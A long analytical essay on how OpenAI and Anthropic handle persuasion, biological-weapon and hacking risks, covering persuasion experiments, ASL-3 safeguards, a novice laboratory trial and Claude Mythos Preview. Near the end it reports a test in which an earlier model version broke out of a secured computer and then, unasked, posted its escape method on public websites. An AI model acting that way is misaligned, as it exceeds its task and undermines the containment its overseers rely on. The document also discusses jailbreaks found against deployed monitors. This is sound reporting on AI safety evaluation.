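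Severity is the hardest criterion for persuasion to meet. A propaganda campaign could help to start a war or a persecution, but only through the decisions of many other people, and a strict reading of the criterion would exclude persuasion for that reason. But OpenAI reads the criterion less strictly for AI self-improvement. It tracks that capability because faster AI progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which is also an indirect route to harm. OpenAI could reply that self-improvement, unlike persuasion, threatens its ability to control every other risk. That distinction is reasonable, but it isn't part of OpenAI's criteria.

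Persuasion is net new in the same way that biological weapons are, even though propaganda is old. In 2021 a small group could not have held a million individual conversations with voters. The final criterion mostly counts against persuasion, because opinions usually shift slowly, opponents can answer back, and people change their minds again. Decisions with a deadline are an exception. Countries rarely rerun an election, for example, so a falsehood that voters believe for a week can affect them for years.

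OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion is defensible if a tracked capability has to lead fairly directly to severe harm. Its decision to leave persuasion out of the research categories is harder to defend. OpenAI made nuclear weapons a research category partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, so a danger can belong there even if it is hard to study. If the main problem with persuasion is that its link to severe harm is uncertain, it needs the kind of research those categories are for.

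### OpenAI's alternative, and the objections

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would replace the persuasion category with three measures. It would address persuasion in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI argued that many persuasion risks need solutions across society. It pointed to its work on a technical standard for recording where content comes from and its support for state laws on the same subject.

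This plan replaces a test before release with rules and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring has the advantage that it can show what people actually do with a model. But it begins only after the public has the model, so it can't warn that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one before people start using it.

Goldman and Kahn interviewed critics of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake given the "increasing persuasive power" of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said persuasion could be gravely dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks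 from their own guidelines just as AI systems were "inching up" on them.

Most of Radsch's examples, though important, fall below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI says its other safety work covers less severe harms. Bogen's objection is harder to answer. OpenAI wrote the criteria and applied them in the same document, so readers can't tell whether the criteria led it to exclude persuasion or it chose criteria that persuasion would fail.

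Some people outside the company agreed with OpenAI. An AI safety researcher, who spoke anonymously because he lacked his employer's permission, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He said the risk was hard to test before release and vaguer than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique that is harsh about much else, also endorses the removal, though it expresses some worry about manipulation and deception. The case for removal rested partly on how hard persuasion risk is to measure, and researchers have since made progress in measuring it.

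### An experiment with champion debaters

In June 2026, researchers mostly from the University of Oxford and UK AISI released a study comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. The revised version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, meaning that they fixed their main analyses in advance.

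In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI models included several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and the debaters could also choose the issues and spend about eight paid hours preparing.

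| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three debaters came back for a second attempt after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write replies as short and as slow as a debater's. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true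 ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

The last experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results weaken the objection that nobody can measure persuasion. Two of the tests OpenAI sketched in 2023 involved political conversations and donations, and Hackenburg and colleagues ran large experiments on both. The AI was well past Medium on OpenAI's old scale, where Medium meant matching an ordinary person. The experiments did not show that it had reached High, because being more persuasive in a 14-minute chat does not establish an ability to change a country's politics. The study also supports the claim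 that the risk is net new, because no campaign in 2021 could have given every voter a private conversation with someone more persuasive than a world champion debater.

It gives much less support on the other criteria. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. Effects that fade this much are hard to call irremediable, although 1.9 points could still decide a close vote. The follow-up also came too late to show how much of the effect would have remained after a week or a month.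 Participants were paid to sit through the conversation, and few voters would do that with a stranger unpaid.

The study also did not measure anything close to severe harm. Given its overall findings, OpenAI has a fair argument for not tracking persuasion but a weaker one for not testing it at all.

### A second list, for regulators

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked capabilities, some Members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft of the EU Code of Practice would make testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code, published three months later, included harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must assess, and OpenAI signed it.

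On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the Code and California's SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document has a different list, closely modelled on the Code's, and a much lower bar for harm.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
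| --- | --- | --- |
| Domains | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident |
| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers each for cyber, CBRN and loss of control; none for manipulation |
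| Before release | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk at High | Remaining risk must be acceptable, with a written justification |
| During development | Critical also requires safeguards, and OpenAI halts work until it has specified them | No equivalent halt |
| Reporting | Test results published for major releases | Model reports, and reports of serious incidents where the law requires them |

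The lists overlap more than a reader would expect from their headings. Tiers 2 and 3 for hacking and biology repeat much of the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Self-improvement appears under loss of control, alongside deception and evading human oversight, though the framework treats the latter two only as research categories. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

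European rules led OpenAI to put manipulation back on one of its lists, but judging by its public documents, it hasn't yet brought back a test. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI's public document has none for manipulation and doesn't yet estimate the probability or severity of harm. That document is only a summary, so the full version for the AI Office may contain more. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory because of the area's "nascency", which is a little odd given that it published four levels of persuasion and eight possible tests in 2023, although it called those levels speculative at the time. It also repeats its view that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it.

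The newer Frontier Governance Framework probably carries more legal weight than the Preparedness Framework. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, and OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the one that meets this requirement. The promise to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and says sometimes goes beyond the law. California may therefore find it harder to enforce the strictest promise OpenAI has made.

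### Who decides

The same people decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and which domains are on the list. The Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. It can accept a remaining risk or act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision.

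OpenAI therefore needed nobody else's agreement to remove persuasion. The 2023 rules called for an internal case for any change to the framework, with evidence for and against, but outsiders can see only the conclusion in the 2025 document. The board had the formal power to overrule the chief executive. However, the outside critique advises readers to "model OpenAI as doing whatever leadership wants" and expresses doubt that the advisory group or the board would object successfully. It gives no example of either having tried.

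In 2023 OpenAI had a Preparedness team, which ran the tests, sent monthly reports to leadership and the board, and made the case for adding new domains. The 2025 rules on decision-making don't give the team a role. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and that the newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on separate subjects. OpenAI said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

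Those three subjects are exactly the tracked categories. OpenAI's statement was a short reply to a journalist, and the company may well have people working on the research categories and on persuasion whom it didn't mention. Still, if responsibility follows the current list, it is unclear whose job it is to argue for additions. This matters more than usual now because OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

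## Biology in 2025: two developers act before they have proof

OpenAI kept biological weapons on its list of tracked risks when it revised its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic's framework covered them too. Between May and July, each company released a model with stricter safeguards against biological misuse and said it had not shown that the model needed them.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025 it released all its models under the second level, ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. ASL-3 adds protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines a model as needing ASL-3 if it could significantly help people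 with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. It wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 was past the threshold, and it called the safeguards precautionary and provisional. It did rule out the need for ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to check whether the next level is needed whenever it raises a model's safeguards. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it at ASL-2.

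The most direct evidence came from a planning exercise. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, and average scores were 25% for the internet group, 42% for the group with Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4, which was 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every plan still contained critical failures.

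Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was sensible with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have meant an uplift of 2.86 times, which is above the 2.8 limit.

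Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts allowed | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.50 rules the danger out; above 0.80 suggests the model has crossed the threshold |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Above the expert average | The expert average, 22.1% |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |
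| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level or better on three | Human level on all four |

Opus 4 appeared dangerous on one of the virology tasks, but it scored well below the level of concern on the weapons questions, slightly behind its predecessor. Anthropic didn't trust the weapons scores much because human grading made them unreliable. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the model for three days. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

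None of these tests took place in a laboratory. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory, or how the uplift it measured would translate to the real world. The evidence was also narrower than the term CBRN implies, because Anthropic ran no chemical, nuclear or radiological tests of its own. It relied on government bodies for those, and it does not publish the nuclear results.

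After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in running them. Its policy also requires the higher level for any model that Anthropic has not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. We would expect a developer that wants to bind itself to commit in advance. But a decision made before the tests is weak evidence about the model, so an outsider can learn more about Opus 4 from the test results than from the ASL-3 label.

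Anthropic's main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, a set of separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections on many questions. Anthropic expects an attacker to need a lot of help over a long time, so it worried much less about a single leaked fact. It also offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks and let vetted users apply for exemptions. To protect the model from theft, it put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

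### OpenAI's forecast and ChatGPT agent

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, OpenAI said it expected that "upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology." A model at that level could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI gave no date or probability. It admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make such a weapon, but said it would be unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI said it would need "near perfection", with human monitors quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

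A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

OpenAI argued that because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, several improvements that might each look minor could together carry a model over the threshold. This is a fair worry, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one could pass a threshold without ever seeing a large jump. But after enough small improvements, the same argument would justify treating any model as High, whatever the tests showed.

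The tests of ChatGPT agent showed a modest improvement, mostly where searching the web helped. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that it did better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model on tasks that depended on gathering many sources, and about as well on other tasks. On ten very hard questions that called for a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. But ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 virology questions, and it remained below the median expert on a test of correcting flawed laboratory protocols.

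OpenAI also gave seven biosecurity experts three to five hours each with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They rated its factual answers close to a specialist's and thought it could save researchers days of work. But they expected it to help graduate students and people with laboratory experience most. A beginner would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model got some details wrong in ways that could set even a semi-experienced person back months. The threshold for High is about novices, so it doesn't describe the people the experts expected the model to help most. OpenAI had identified help to experts as a second danger and says its safeguards cover that as well.

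In June, OpenAI predicted that models would reach High. In July, it said only that it would treat one as if it had, which did not strictly confirm the forecast. OpenAI also decides which models to treat as High, so if it had predicted only that it would treat a model that way, it could have made the forecast come true at any time. The forecast was still useful as notice, because in it OpenAI described its planned safeguards and announced a July biodefence meeting for government researchers and non-profits.

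ChatGPT agent refuses some biological requests, and two automated monitors check its traffic. A fast monitor picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower one, which decides whether the user may see that content. OpenAI can ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. Before launch, 16 people with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous help from the product with its safeguards in place, and 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI says it fixed each of these or decided on review that the content was acceptable. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI says it patched them all.

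In a separate exercise, contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour written quizzes on biological threats. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, it was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the exercise to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a small benefit. The participants also had the version with safeguards, so the result is mainly evidence about the safeguards.

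### What a test can rule out

Anthropic divides its tests into two types. A rule-out test checks for an ability that a dangerous model would need, such as answering questions about laboratory problems. If the model fails a good rule-out test, the developer can be fairly confident that it is below the threshold. A pass removes that reason for confidence but doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold, since a dangerous model may need many other abilities too. A rule-in test is meant to show the dangerous ability itself, usually by giving people the model and measuring how much better they do. These tests are slow and expensive, and most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

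Models tend to pass the easy tests well before anyone has finished the hard ones. In between, a developer can't honestly say that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, so "cannot rule out" is accurate. But readers can't tell from that phrase how far past the easy tests the model is. The system cards for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are valuable mainly because they report the scores, including those that weaken the case for alarm.

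OpenAI later used similar wording about hacking. The uncertainty is harder to resolve in biology, because testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated network, but no responsible tester would have novices make a real biological weapon.

### The costs of waiting and of acting early

The argument for acting before the evidence is complete depends on a comparison of costs, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is past the threshold. If it is, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack costing $1 trillion before the tests are finished. The expected cost of waiting is:

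0.20 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $200 million

Safeguards that removed half of that risk would be worth up to $100 million. But if the chance of an attack were one in a million, the expected cost of waiting would be only $200,000, and the same safeguards would be hard to justify on these grounds. The case for them therefore depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody has measured and which a model's test scores do not show.

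An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards, even though he could not say for sure that it was dangerous. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

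Acting early also creates problems, many of them for legitimate biologists. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's slower monitor caught about 84% of the content it was meant to catch, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose to block some harmless work rather than let more dangerous content through. Anthropic also expected to block some harmless requests, and said that running the classifiers would moderately increase its computing costs.

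Outsiders can't check every safeguard. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical blog post about the release, faults OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own security standard for High models, and adds that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". This difficulty weakens the precautionary case somewhat, since safeguards are only worth their drawbacks if they work. Outsiders can test a public product's refusals and monitors by trying to jailbreak it, but they can't easily test how well the company protects the model from theft.

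A developer's precautions also cover only its own models, and OpenAI warned in June that other organisations might not be as careful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that anyone can download. Across many kinds of harmful request, Beam refuses or changes the subject 88.9% of the time. But someone running a downloaded model on their own computers can try to train it to stop refusing, and no company monitors the conversation or bans the user.

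### Written tests and expert virologists

Both developers relied partly on questions from SecureBio, whose best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025). It covers the practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, and many of its questions include images. In the hardest version, each question comes with several statements, and a model scores only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed, on average, once in 32 attempts.

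Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, and Anthropic treated that score as the threshold for concern. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2, had already passed it. By the time of Opus 4, Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish models that needed stronger safeguards from those that didn't. Anthropic evidently didn't believe that beating experts on the test was enough to make a model dangerous.

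There are good reasons for that view. Reflection AI describes the test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice whose experiment has failed may not know which detail matters, how to phrase the question, or whether the answer is wrong. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising healthy cells by eye, which people pick up by practising or watching someone else. A 2025 review by Ho and Berg made the same criticism of biology tests in general, that they do not measure hands-on skill or show whether a plan would work in practice.

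Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph might supply some of what a beginner would otherwise learn from a supervisor. The obvious way to find out how much tacit knowledge matters is to put beginners in a laboratory.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

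In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area to two groups. All had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. Opus 4, the model Anthropic had warned about, was available from the start. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High with the same precautionary wording it used for ChatGPT agent, was available for the last two weeks.

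Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, using safe materials, on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and, before being randomly assigned to groups, four hours of training in using AI, but no instruction in the laboratory work. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

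The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%). That difference fell just short of significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

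Weaker evidence also favoured AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the AI group. After seeing that so few people had finished, they combined results across tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore plausibly have anything from an effect that makes success about a quarter less likely to one that more than doubles the chances. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%.

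The trial was too small to settle the question because the work was so hard. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A difference of one person between the groups is therefore poor evidence that AI doesn't help.

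Some details suggest why strong test scores did not produce strong results. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials in one task. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

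The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and didn't have to find materials, which would be a serious obstacle for an attacker, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. But they couldn't study outside the sessions and had at most 156 hours, while a determined person might spend a year and get better at using the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

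The trial arguably makes the most alarming reading of the 2025 warnings less likely, because it would have shown if Opus 4 had turned most beginners into competent virologists. In Anthropic's written exercise, people with Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as well as people without it, while in the laboratory the best estimate was 1.4 times. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that written exercises overstate how much AI helps beginners in practice. Neither company had claimed that its model made novices competent. They had said they couldn't rule out meaningful help, and the trial doesn't rule it out either, because its uncertainty interval reaches 2.62. The 2025 warnings have not been independently confirmed.

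The results appeared in February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for them, it would have either released the model without ASL-3 or held it back for most of a year, and the answer would still have been unclear. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but take longer, and developers would probably have replaced the models by the time it ended.

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of major AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues say the funders were consulted but had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main analysis before they knew which group each participant was in, and this limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

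### Known weapons and novel ones

In 2026 Anthropic separated two dangers that people often confuse. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and use them. This is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, where the obstacle to making them is a shortage of exceptional experts. Evidence about beginners in a laboratory is relevant to CB-1 but almost irrelevant to CB-2, because a team attempting a novel weapon would already include trained scientists.

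Anthropic's language about known weapons has become firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on its April 2026 system card, records that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In July Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it said it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them, and that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is a much stronger claim than "cannot rule out". Anthropic doesn't make it about every model it releases. In June it judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability, though it was uncertain.

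In 2026 OpenAI was still applying its original label, High, to new models, including GPT-5.5 and a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. It reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a private test based on real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. A model that is better at solving laboratory problems is a more useful product for scientists, but it could also be more useful to someone making a weapon.

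No laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues' appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. The newer models may well have closed part of the gap, since some failures in the trial came from factual mistakes that better models should make less often. They may help much less with the parts of the work that people learn by hand. Until someone runs such a trial, Anthropic's firmer claim rests mainly on its own tests and on experts it chose.

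Classification now matters most at the CB-2 threshold, which Anthropic revised on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds considerably harder to reach.

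Two weeks later Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A reader of the old definition could reasonably have expected the opposite conclusion. The new definition may describe the danger better, because a model that only saves a capable team some time does not remove the team's need for rare experts. But Anthropic changed the threshold just as its models were approaching it. It could address the suspicion that it did so to avoid crossing the threshold by publishing how it would have judged Mythos 5 under the old definition.

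## Claude Mythos Preview: what Anthropic claimed and what outside testers found

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released models to the public while admitting that they couldn't rule out a biological danger. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had already found and exploited serious flaws in widely used software, and it did not release the model to the public. Claims about hacking are easier to check than claims about biology, but in April outsiders could check only a small part of what Anthropic said it had found.

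### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks, or exploits. Anthropic said that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said the model had found nearly all of them, and written many of the exploits, without human steering.

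Anthropic gave three examples, which the software's maintainers had already patched:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security: a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, video software that countless other programs use: a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.
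- The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers: several flaws that the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and instead offered access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws it could disclose.

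Anthropic wanted to eventually let everyone use models this capable, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these on a less risky Claude Opus model. The Glasswing partners worked without such blocks. Anthropic said in the system card that it would monitor their use for signs of misuse but not cut off exchanges automatically, so that trusted defenders could use the model fully.

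### A decision the RSP did not require

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to hold the model back "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February. The system card gives Anthropic's conclusions on four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, models that act against their developer's intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The card covers hacking, which isn't one of the four, in a separate chapter. Anthropic said it restricted access because the model could find and exploit zero-days on its own, which would help attackers as well as defenders if everyone had it.

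In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave a more specific explanation in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026). They wrote that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons for its limited release. They were most worried that it could turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and then combine those parts into a complete one.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, to its own disadvantage, when its rules did not require it to, which makes the warning more believable. But it could have released the model to everyone the following week without breaking the RSP, because it had set no threshold for hacking in advance. Without a threshold, outsiders could not have known which test result would lead Anthropic to withhold a model, and nobody can say which result would oblige it to withhold the next one. OpenAI at least tracks cybersecurity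 and has published two levels for it.

The public also learned of the model fairly late. Anthropic's staff had used an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, the company's first of that kind. Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. This gave them the head start that such a programme is meant to provide, but no one else could examine Anthropic's reasoning during those weeks.

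Limited access also protects less against unauthorised actions by the model than against misuse, because such actions can happen with an honest user too. Anthropic described an example in the same system card. In a test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic stressed that this computer was separate from the systems that run the model, and that the model had not shown it could reach its own weights (the numbers that make it up). Anthropic had seen severe incidents of this kind only in earlier versions. Still, it described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do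 more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong.

### What outsiders could check in April

Anthropic's claims about patched flaws were the easiest to check. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives technical details of some of them, so a specialist could confirm from the old code that those flaws existed, but not how much help the model had or how often it had failed. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), which summarised the technical post, reports that the search that found the OpenBSD flaw took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 in total, and also turned up dozens of other findings. That is less than $20 a run, but nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed, so a buyer has to pay for the whole search.

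The benchmark results were harder to check, because outsiders could look at how a test worked but mostly couldn't run it on the model. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, and reported that it solved each one on all ten attempts. Anthropic acknowledged that the test had become too easy to be informative. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce an old flaw in real software from a description. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

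Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym may have been smaller than it looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts Opus 4.6's score at 74%, in line with a note in a later Anthropic system card. That narrows the gap from 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also thinks models are close to the highest score they can get on CyberGym, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague for any model to follow.

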